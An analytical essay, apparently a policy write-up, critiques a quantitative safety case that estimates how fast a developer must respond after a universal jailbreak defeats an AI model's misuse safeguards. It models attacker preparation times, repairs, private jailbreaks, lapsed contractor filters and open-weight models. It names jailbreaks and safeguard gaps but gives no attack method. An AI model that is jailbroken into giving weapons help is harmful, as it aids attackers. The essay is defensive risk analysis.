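| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an AI model that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model |
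| Q | Dangerous requests a novice makes per day with that unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

The red team measures only the last of these. The others depend on expert judgement, though tests of the model inform two of them.

The yearly risk in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral gives the average chance of success per attempt, with the chance at each length of attempt weighted by the share of novices who invest that much time. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year. Uplift is the risk with the AI model minus the risk without it.

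In a hypothetical example, novices make ten attempts a year, each causing $1 billion of damage if it succeeds. Half of the novices spend one month on their attempt, 30% spend three months and 20% spend a year.

| | No AI model | Model with safeguards | Model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 1 month | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| After 3 months | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3% |
| After 12 months | 2% | 3% | 10% |
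| Average chance | 0.60% | 0.86% | 3.15% |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $86 million | $315 million |

The safeguarded model adds $26 million a year, and the unprotected one adds $255 million. Two-thirds of the risk without AI comes from the 20% of novices who keep going for a year. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people persist that long, and no study has measured how many planners give up.

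The equation that Clymer and colleagues give for the risk without AI almost certainly contains a misprint. Their definitions and accompanying text make clear that it should use p_none(t), but it uses p_pre(t), the success curve for the unprotected model. In the example, the printed equation would put the risk without AI at $315 million, and the safeguarded model would appear to prevent $229 million of damage a year. The printed equation could never show a safeguarded model adding risk, because safeguards can only slow a novice down in the simulation.

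### How safeguards slow a novice down

The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. A novice who would have needed r/Q days to make r requests now needs r/Q + E(r) days and ends up with the same chance of success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_post is the success curve for the safeguarded model. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so 90 requests to an unprotected model take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards 90 times takes another 20 days, his chance of success on day 50 is what it would have been on day 30 without them. This extra time, E(r), varies from person to person, so the developer has to average over its possible values. A universal jailbreak reduces E(r) almost to zero, which makes the safeguarded curve almost the same as the unprotected one.

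This equation can understate the risk if the safeguards are very strong, because it assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order whatever the delay. If evading the filters took a year, the equation would give novices a lower chance of success than people working without any AI, making the uplift negative. Real novices would presumably stop using the chatbot and carry on without it. Using the higher of the p_post and p_none curves would fix this.

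Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can choose inputs that make each one err on the side of caution. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is still generally more useful than no model. They also warn against too much caution, since a model that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies needlessly.

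### The simulated jailbreak

The simulation applies the model to a developer whose safeguards suddenly fail. Novices start their attempts on random dates, and at first each novice's chance of success grows along the slower, safeguarded curve. Then somebody releases a universal jailbreak, and from that day everyone can use the developer's AI as if it had no safeguards.

A novice who is partway through keeps his progress. The simulation finds the point on the faster curve with the same chance of success and moves him along that curve from there. For each day, it adds up the chances of success of the attempts that end that day, then multiplies the total by the damage per success and by 365 to get a yearly rate. Clymer and colleagues averaged many such runs with different random starting dates, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

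In their simulation, risk levels off some months after the model's release, climbs quickly after the jailbreak, and levels off again at a higher rate. It crosses the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appears. Even if no repair works, the developer can restrict access to the model before then, so they judge one month to be enough. They chose one month arbitrarily, to represent however long a real developer would need. They also suggest practising the response before release.

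The limit applies to a yearly rate of expected damage, so crossing it does not mean that an attack happens that day. A developer that responds a week late has run a somewhat higher risk for a week, and even one that responds in time runs some extra risk from the first day.

The pseudo-code printed with the simulation appears to contain two errors. It adds a novice's progress before the jailbreak to a figure that already includes it, which would overstate the risk afterwards and make the limit arrive too early. It also measures the length of every attempt from the start of the simulation instead of the start of the attempt. If the real program did that, risk would eventually fall towards zero, because hardly any attempt lasts as long as the whole simulation. The published curve levels off instead, so the real program must differ from the printed one in at least that respect.

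### How the delay depends on the inputs

Risk in the simulation rises gradually after the jailbreak, because the program counts an attempt's success only when the attempt ends. An attempt that ends one day after the jailbreak has had one day of better help, while one that ends three months after it has had up to three months. The delay before risk crosses the limit therefore depends largely on how long attempts last, which the experts estimated. The paper's interactive website gives the example's input values.

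A simplified version shows how sensitive the delay is to the length of attempts and the effect of the jailbreak. Suppose every attempt lasts L days, the chance of success grows by the same amount each day, and the jailbreak makes it grow k times as fast. Risk is then 1 + (k − 1)x/L times its normal level x days after the jailbreak, for x up to L. If the limit is twice the normal level, risk reaches it after L/(k − 1) days.

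| Length of every attempt | Days until risk doubles, progress 5 times as fast | Days until risk doubles, progress 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 15 | 7 |
| 180 days | 45 | 20 |
| 360 days | 90 | 40 |

The simulation reproduces the three months when attempts last a year and the gain in speed is fivefold. In at least half of the other combinations, risk crosses the limit before a 30-day response is complete. As AI models improve, k probably rises, because an unprotected model gives more help while the safeguarded one gives about as little as before.

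The time available to respond also depends on how far the developer's normal risk is below the limit. The rules that Clymer and colleagues propose let a developer release a model whenever its estimated risk is below the limit. If normal risk is already at nine-tenths of the limit, then even with year-long attempts and a fivefold gain, risk crosses the limit after 10 days. A developer that wants a month to respond has to keep its normal risk well below the limit, and the simulation could help it work out how far.

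Attack records don't provide a reliable value for T. Most of the active shooters in the FBI's study would not count as making an attempt, and the published summaries of chemical and biological cases give no preparation times. T also differs from preparation time because it includes the reading and planning that a novice does before any practical step.

### Better attacks or earlier ones

In this model, AI affects an attempt only by raising its chance of success for a given amount of time. The distribution of time invested stays the same, so a novice who would have spent a year still spends a year after the jailbreak, but with a better chance of success. In reality, people might instead use the help to finish sooner.

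The simplified version gives a very different result if novices attack as soon as they reach the chance of success they would have settled for without the jailbreak. Suppose again that attempts normally last 360 days and the jailbreak makes progress five times as fast. A novice who starts after the jailbreak needs 72 days. Those already partway through speed up immediately, so five times as many people as usual finish each day. Risk stays at five times its normal level for 72 days and then returns to normal. A limit of twice the normal level would be broken on the first day, so no response time would be short enough.

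This is an extreme case because it assumes that everyone learns of the jailbreak at once and that all the work speeds up. Some people would take days or weeks to hear of it, and practical work speeds up much less than desk work. But real attackers would probably finish a little earlier and also have a better chance of success, so the simulated three months is likely to be too long for the inputs that produced it. The size of the error depends on how much of the work is practical, which the model doesn't represent separately.

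### Two months for noticing

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but in the main statement of the claim, the month for responding starts when the developer identifies the growing risk. So in the example, the developer has about two months to notice the risk. If noticing and repairing together take less than three months, risk stays below the limit.

The imaginary developer's red team keeps attacking the model throughout the release and searches social media and black markets for other people's methods. The developer pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys those on sale if the price drops to what a novice might pay. It retrains its filters every 24 hours on whatever it has found, so ordinary jailbreaks would last about a day. The one-month response is for the rare jailbreak that retraining can't stop.

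Two months is probably plenty of time to respond to a published jailbreak, which is the case the simulation describes. Other failures can last longer. Anthropic's filters were off for contractors for eleven months before anyone fixed this. A private jailbreak could also go unnoticed for more than two months, and by its February 2026 risk report Anthropic had already scaled back its searches of past conversations for jailbreaks. But a private jailbreak would help only the few people who had it, so the total risk would rise much less than in the simulation.

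An unnoticed jailbreak also undermines the forecast in the safety case. The developer is supposed to check continually that risk would stay below the limit for another month even if every safeguard failed today. That check starts from the current level of risk, which the developer will underestimate if it has missed a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak has been circulating unnoticed for 70 days in the simplified version, with year-long attempts and a fivefold gain. The developer, believing its safeguards intact, forecasts that losing them all today would raise risk to 1.3 times its normal level within a month. Risk is already 1.8 times normal and will pass the limit, which is twice normal, within about three weeks.

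### What a repair leaves behind

Clymer and colleagues simulate only a jailbreak that nobody repairs, but their assumptions imply that a successful repair would work well. The simulated novices make a fixed number of requests each day and gain nothing meaningful from making more, so a novice who loses access on day 30 has had only 30 days' worth of help.

If people can instead collect and save most of the answers they need while the safeguards are down, the repair hinders only those who start afterwards. The table compares the two possibilities, again with 360-day attempts, a fivefold gain and a limit of twice the normal risk. Each figure is a multiple of the normal level.

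| Days after the jailbreak | No repair | Repair on day 30, help ends | Repair on day 30, answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 180 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 360 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With saved answers, risk reaches the limit on day 90 whether or not the developer repaired the safeguards on day 30. To prevent that, the developer would have to repair them before many people had collected what they needed, perhaps within days. The last column is a worst case because it assumes that every novice foresees all his questions and asks them in time, which novices who don't know what will go wrong can't do. But as models put more into each answer, the actual risk gets closer to the figures in that column, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it can't confidently say how likely such short, intensive use is.

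The safety case therefore depends as much on Q, the rate at which a novice can use answers, as on the one-month response time. Clymer and colleagues imagine experts judging that a novice gains nothing from more than three answered requests a day. Researchers could test this more easily than most of the other inputs. In a laboratory trial, they could give some volunteers a week of unlimited help followed by none, and compare them with volunteers who have help throughout.

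### More people trying

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt attacks or when they start. The AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the paper, expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow after a model's release. This doesn't contradict the assumption, because most of those people want to get past a filter and have no violent plan. But a widely publicised jailbreak could persuade someone that an attack had become feasible.

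New attackers would not shorten the simulated delay much if their projects took a year, because none of them would finish before the developer responded. They would matter more if some projects were short or if the developer took many months to respond. A jailbroken chatbot might also help novices persist when they would otherwise have given up in frustration, but the simulation excludes this because it holds T fixed.

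*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of computer crime in which AI can change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. AI is also likely to increase the number of attempts more in computer crime than in biology, because hackers can easily repeat an attack. Still, Clymer and colleagues let AI change only the chance of success, so their model would miss any increase in the other three factors.

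### Attacks that are too fast for the model

Clymer and colleagues leave for future work any attack that takes only a few days or a few requests. Their two-week minimum also excludes such attacks from the simulation, so none would appear in its results even if they were common. The safety case rules them out with a separate claim, that the AI model can raise risk above the limit only by helping novices along the chosen route. Only expert assessment supports this claim. If the experts have overlooked a quicker route, or a trained insider who needs only a few answers, the simulation wouldn't reveal the mistake, even if it were correct.

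The case is also harder to make when there are many routes to harm, because no set of test requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy to get past the safeguards, on the theory that someone who can't manage those won't manage the rest. This helps estimate how strong the safeguards are, but not how fast someone could use the answers.

### Critics and real-world use

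Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They count Clymer and colleagues' paper among those that concentrate on the decision to release a model and say little about its development. They argue that in established practice, engineers work on a safety case from the start of a system's design until its retirement. An aircraft engine's safety depends on decisions made throughout its design, and passing a final test is only part of the evidence for it.

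That criticism bears on response time, because training decisions affect how much dangerous help a jailbroken model can give. A developer that removed dangerous material from the training data might produce a model that helped novices less even without safeguards. In the simplified version, lowering the gain from fivefold to threefold doubles the time before risk crosses the limit, from 90 days to 180 for year-long attempts. Clymer and colleagues mention such measures in an appendix, but note that existing methods of removing knowledge after training are fragile, and that filtering the data may fail because the same knowledge has harmless uses.

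Feakins and colleagues also describe the standard in British safety regulation of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires more than staying below a fixed limit. If a developer could repair a filter in three days at little cost, taking a month would be unacceptable even if the simulation showed that a month was safe. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues similarly expect developers to respond as fast as feasible, even when risk is already below the limit.

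Feakins and colleagues report that another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks developers should collect evidence instead of building safety cases, because the format has bad effects on how people reason. For example, someone who reads only the outline of the argument for the one-month figure sees a claim, a policy and a simulation that agree with each other, and could easily miss that the simulation's inputs are invented.

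No developer appears to have used the calculation in a published safety case. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report has a similar structure, with weeks-long projects, universal jailbreaks and a promise to notice and respond. But the company decided that confident figures for the risk of catastrophe were "not currently feasible". Instead, it aimed to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in each. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made "a full valid safety case".

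Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also describes risk mostly in words rather than numbers. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company says it can measure how well its models do on tests, but has trouble using the scores to estimate how much a model would help someone over a project lasting months. Clymer and colleagues call this quantity p_pre(t), and their simulation can't run without it.

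The simulation requires an estimate of the chance of real-world success after anywhere from two weeks to a year or more. Anthropic's closest measurement comes from a trial that scored weapons plans participants drafted in two days. Participants using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% average for those with only the internet. All the plans contained critical failures.

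A real developer would also lack the numerical risk limit that the simulation uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' biological thresholds and quotes them word for word. Anthropic's current policy asks for "a compelling argument" that individuals or small teams are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Without a figure for "significantly", nobody can calculate how many days pass before risk exceeds the limit. Clymer and colleagues anticipated this, and the first step of their method is to convert such wording into numbers, but the conversion is a judgement that could change the answer by weeks.

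Later research could fill some of the gaps. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) offers another simulation-based method for estimating the threat from novices, as groundwork for safety cases. It divides a biological project into four stages, which might allow experts to estimate the time for each stage instead of guessing a single curve. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that there is no agreed way yet to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how they reassess them after new findings. It also recommends separate reports for each way a company offers a model, which would have covered the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off. By contrast, the example safety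 case uses a single set of safeguards for everybody.

At least the jailbreak in the simulation is realistic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. A developer can therefore expect to face one, and could use the simulation beforehand to find out which assumptions would make a one-month response too slow.

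## A worked comparison of preparation times and response times

The calculation below combines records of past attackers with developers' response times to estimate roughly how many people would finish preparing before a repair. It is an illustration, and some of its inputs are guesses, but readers can repeat it with different ones.

For preparation, this comparison uses the average planning times of the two types of attacker that Lindekilde and colleagues studied, 4 months for Volatile attackers and 10 months for Autonomous ones. It uses planning times because the average preparation time for Autonomous attackers, 48 months, is implausibly long. The response times are 10 days, the upper end of Anthropic's usual range for a small repair; one month, the figure in Clymer and colleagues' safety case; and three months, for a failure that needs a new kind of defence or that the developer is slow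 to notice. The comparison counts each month as 30 days.

### Attempts begun when the safeguards fail

Suppose a group of people start preparing on the day the safeguards fail. The simplest assumption is that each has the same chance of finishing in any given month, however long they have already been preparing. Preparation times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of people who have finished after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average preparation time in months. If the average is 4 months and the developer responds after one month, 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%, will have finished by then.

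| Response time | Finished, 4-month average | Finished, 10-month average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8% | 3% |
| 1 month | 22% | 10% |
| 3 months | 53% | 26% |

"Finished" covers arrests as well as attacks, because the averages include both. Three of the ten people in the Volatile group and five of the 23 in the Autonomous group never attacked. If arrests and attacks happen at the same pace, about 15% of the faster group and 7% of the slower group would attack within a month.

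### The same average with a different spread

The studies of lone attackers publish average preparation times without distributions, so they don't show how many attackers prepared much faster than average. The nearest substitute is *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012), which fitted curves to the durations of 30 plots by groups and individuals that ended between September 2001 and June 2011.

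Court records rarely give the day a plot began, so Kaplan set an earliest and a latest plausible start for each plot and treated every day in between as equally likely. The plots lasted 270 days (nine months) on average, close to the Autonomous figure. A curve with two phases, one for settling on a target and method and another for arranging and carrying out the attack, fitted the data significantly better than an exponential curve (p ≈ 0.006). In the simplest version, both phases take equally long on average, and the share of plots finished after *t* months is 1 − (1 + 2*t*/*m*)e^(−2*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average total length in months.

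| Response time | 4-month average, exponential | 4-month average, two phases | 10-month average, exponential | 10-month average, two phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1 month | 22% | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 months | 53% | 44% | 26% | 12% |

Very short attempts are rare under the two-phase curve because a person has to get through both phases. A quick repair therefore looks much more effective, and a one-month response looks comfortably fast enough for the slower group. A three-month response is still too slow for 44% of the faster group.

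By Kaplan's own dates, at most three of the 30 plots lasted under a month, because in the other 27 even the latest plausible start falls at least 30 days before the end. But he counted from the decision to attack, which comes before practical preparation, and 28 of the 35 plots he identified ended in arrest. He drew most of the 35 from federal prosecutions over plans to attack Americans, which probably include few people who decide and act within days.

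The true distribution of preparation times could also be worse for developers than the exponential one. If half the attackers take a week and the other half take 233 days, the average is again 120 days. But a developer would gain nothing by cutting its response from three months to ten days, because half the attackers would have finished before day ten and the rest would still be preparing at three months. The active shooters the FBI studied resemble this pattern, since more than half of those with datable preparation took less than a week.

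### Attempts already under way

Safeguards can also fail while some people are partway through an attempt. Suppose every attempt lasts exactly four months and people are at random stages when the failure happens. If the response takes one month, 25% of them finish before it is complete, because they were already in their last month. With ten-month attempts, the share is 10%.

| Response time | 4-month attempts | 10-month attempts |
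|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8% | 3% |
| 1 month | 25% | 10% |
| 3 months | 75% | 30% |

The choice of curve matters much less for plots already in progress than for attempts that begin on the day of the failure. Kaplan's method for these plots, with his two-phase curve, gives shares of 24% and 10% for a one-month response. For any curve, the share that finishes before the response can't exceed the response time divided by the average preparation time.

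If people start plots at a steady rate, preparation time doesn't affect how many attempts end while a developer responds. Kaplan estimated that 3.06 of the plots he could date began each year and lasted 0.74 years on average, so about 2.26 were in progress at any time. If plots had lasted twice as long, twice as many would have been in progress, but half as large a share would have ended in any month. Either way, about one plot would end every four months. So a developer can't cite long preparation times as evidence that fewer attacks will happen while it makes a repair.

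Longer preparation reduces how much help the unprotected model can have given attackers who finish during the response. If attempts take four months, someone who finishes during a one-month response has had the model for two weeks on average, an eighth of his preparation. If attempts take ten months, it is a twentieth. A minority of those who finish during the response also started after the failure, so they could have used the model throughout. Under the exponential curve, they make up about 12% of those finishing during a one-month response if attempts average four months, and 5% if attempts average ten. With a three-month response, the shares are 30% and 14%.

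### How the attacker needs the help

A repair affects every attacker who is still preparing only if they all need the model until they finish. Three patterns of need for the model give very different results.

If a universal jailbreak is available 10% to 20% of the time, the most that Anthropic expected in 2025, an attacker with a 90-day project has access on 9 to 18 days. If the developer fixes each jailbreak after five days, this availability means that a new one appears every 25 to 50 days.

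| When the attacker needs the model | What he gets |
|---|---|
| Throughout the 90 days | 9 to 18 days of access, in two to four spells |
| During one difficult ten-day step | A 30% to 60% chance that at least one spell overlaps with the step |
| For one session, at any time | At least one spell, and so all the help he needs |

In the first case, repairs leave the attacker without help on at least 80% of the days. Whether that stops him depends on whether he can ask his questions ahead of time. At three answered requests a day, the rate in Clymer and colleagues' example, 9 to 18 days of help would give him 27 to 54 answers. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens. He would have enough answers in total, but he couldn't ask about problems that came up between the periods when he had help.

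In the second case, the attacker can often wait. Someone who reaches the difficult step on a random day would wait about 8 days on average if jailbreaks are available one day in five, and about 20 days if they are available one day in ten. Repairs would lengthen his project by a few weeks. They would stop him only if he lost patience, somebody noticed him in the meantime, or the developer closed gaps so well that no new jailbreak appeared.

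In the third case, the attacker has what he needs before the developer can realistically finish a repair, or even start one. Anthropic provisionally left this kind of threat out of its main analysis.

Anthropic's public challenge gives some reason to think that a single session would not have been enough in 2025. People who had already extracted answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three hours of active work for the last one. At that rate, 30 questions would take at least 90 hours. However, the filters in that test were larger and stricter than the ones Anthropic released, and people may need to ask newer models fewer questions. A trained insider may have only one or two questions.

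After a single session, only action against the person can help. Anthropic's safety policy allows for this, since its examples of a prompt response include reporting to the police and keeping the records needed to do so. There is usually time to act. Under the exponential curve, 92% of attackers are still preparing ten days after they begin if preparation takes four months on average, and 97% if it takes ten months. But the developer has to find the conversation among the chats of hundreds of millions of users, and the police have to recognise the danger in it.

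### Adding people who give up and people whom others stop

Some attackers drop their plans, and police or relatives stop others. Let *f* be the monthly rate at which people finish preparing, *s* the rate at which others stop them, and *g* the rate at which they give up. If all three rates stay constant, the share who carry out an attack within *t* months is

*f*/(*f* + *s* + *g*) × (1 − e^(−(*f* + *s* + *g*)*t*))

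The share who ever attack is the first fraction alone.

Lindekilde and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of *s*. Others stopped 30% of the Volatile attackers, who planned for four months on average, and 22% of the Autonomous attackers, who planned for ten. That is about 7.5% and 2.2% a month, and the starting case below uses 5%. The 10% a month for giving up is a guess, though it is close to the dropout rate in the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance. The starting case also assumes that attackers finish in four months on average if nothing interrupts them. This probably makes them too quick, because arrests cut some plots short and so lower the recorded averages.

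Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their starting values. The first results column counts people who need the model until they finish and who attack before the repair. The second counts everyone who needs only one session, on the first day, and goes on to attack.

| Change | Need help throughout | Need one session |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 4 months to prepare, 1 month to respond | 21% | 63% |
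| Response takes 10 days | 8% | 63% |
| Response takes 3 months | 44% | 63% |
| Preparation averages 10 months | 9% | 40% |
| Preparation averages 2 months | 37% | 77% |
| Two-phase curve instead of exponential | 8% | 59% |
| Nobody is stopped | 21% | 71% |
| Others stop 20% a month | 19% | 45% |
| Nobody gives up | 22% | 83% |
| 20% give up each month | 20% | 50% |

The result changes most with whether attackers need continuous help or only one session. The repair fails to stop 21% of those who need continuous help and 63% of those who need one session. For people who need continuous help, the result depends mostly on preparation time and response time. The rates of giving up and being caught hardly matter, because a month is too short for either to remove many people. For people who needed only one session, those rates matter a great deal and the speed of the repair makes no difference.

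The ranges in the table differ in width, which makes some inputs look more important than others. Doubling one input at a time gives a fairer comparison. If the response takes two months instead of one, the 21% becomes 34%, and if people prepare twice as fast, it becomes 37%. Doubling either the rate at which people give up or the rate at which others stop them lowers it only to 20%.

The table also gives an idea of what a developer could achieve by reporting users. Suppose the developer notices half of the people who got their help in one session and tells the police within ten days. If the police then stop everyone reported who has not yet attacked, the 63% falls to 35%. If they stop half of them, it falls to 49%. Even the second result is better than any repair could achieve for this group. But both results depend on invented success rates, and the authorities have sometimes failed to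 stop people they already suspected.

### Failures the developer never learns of

A developer can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, so attackers can get help for as long as they want it. In the calculation, this has the same effect as an attacker who needs only one session. In the starting case, 63% of those who get help go on to attack. If the developer discovers and repairs the weakness only after eleven months, which is how long Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, 62% finish before the repair.

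No one is known to have misused that gap. But the contractor failure began in May 2025, the same month as the report in which Anthropic wrote that periods with its output filters down would be worse than a public jailbreak and that it expected them to be rare.

Private jailbreaks are the other main example. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would buy one and use it for weeks, because the seller would have to avoid anyone who might report it or claim the reward, and the buyer would risk detection on a black market. That judgement also depends on other people soon finding the same method, which is less certain now that Anthropic's automated system has outperformed its bounty participants.

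A private jailbreak still does less harm than a public one if it reaches few enough people. In the starting case, an unrepaired jailbreak lets about three times as large a share of its users attack as one that the developer repairs in a month, so it does more harm only if it reaches more than about a third as many people. If a published jailbreak helped 100 people preparing attacks, about 21 would attack before the repair. If a private one helped five, about three would attack. The comparison assumes that everybody needs continuous help and that the private users are no more capable than the others, though someone able to find or buy such a method may well be more capable.

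### Models that anyone can download

Repairs also can't reach the copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves. Organisations value such models because they can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not changing. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their safeguards are much easier to remove than those of closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, and the report's concern is with highly motivated people. Malicious users may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, without the closed model's developer seeing them do it.

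Open models limit how much a fast response can help, because a person who loses access to a closed model can download an open one instead, if it is good enough. The calculation therefore also needs the number of months by which the best open models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open model of June 2026,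 matched the overall ability of a closed model released about six months earlier and the hacking ability of one released four months earlier. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that its successor, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

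| Source | Date | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 17 mixed tests | 4 to 6 (public), 8 to 10 (private) |

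The estimates range from three to ten months, partly because the tests differ. Developers can train a model on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more accurate. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, rated the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The gap in hacking ability may also have widened since the summer. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were due to be published, and found it well below the newest closed models.

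None of these figures measures how much open models would help with a biological or chemical weapon, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. In CAISI's tests, the gap was much smaller on general science questions than in hacking. GLM-5.2 answered 74.5% of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8, while on a test of exploiting software flaws it scored 21.4% against 38.1%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were right. These results suggest that the gap in biological knowledge could be shorter than the hacking figures imply.

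A lone attacker may also have to wait longer than the table suggests. The largest open models need powerful servers. A person can rent these, but the rental company will then have a record of the customer and may have reason to investigate. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models within a year. Someone who wants complete privacy may therefore be up to a year behind the best models.

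The table shows how many of the people who start preparing on the day a closed model first becomes dangerous are still preparing when an open model reaches the same ability some months later. It assumes that the closed model's safeguards never fail, that preparation times follow the exponential curve, and that nobody gives up or is stopped.

| Open model arrives after | Still preparing, 4-month average | Still preparing, 10-month average |
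|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 37% | 67% |
| 7 months | 17% | 50% |
| 10 months | 8% | 37% |

Fixing a safeguard quickly works best against people who prepare slowly, but they are also the most likely to still be preparing when a downloadable model catches up with the closed one. Even perfect safeguards on the closed model delay them by several months. The delay is valuable because some will give up and others will be caught, but it ends for everyone at once, including people who had postponed their plans.

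Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months in biology, as they do elsewhere, an open model that could help as much with biological weapons would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. The later part of that range looks more likely, because the best open model in October was still only as good at hacking as leading models had been the previous spring. A person who runs such a model at home leaves no conversation for a developer to flag, so only relatives, acquaintances, suppliers and the police could notice what he is doing.
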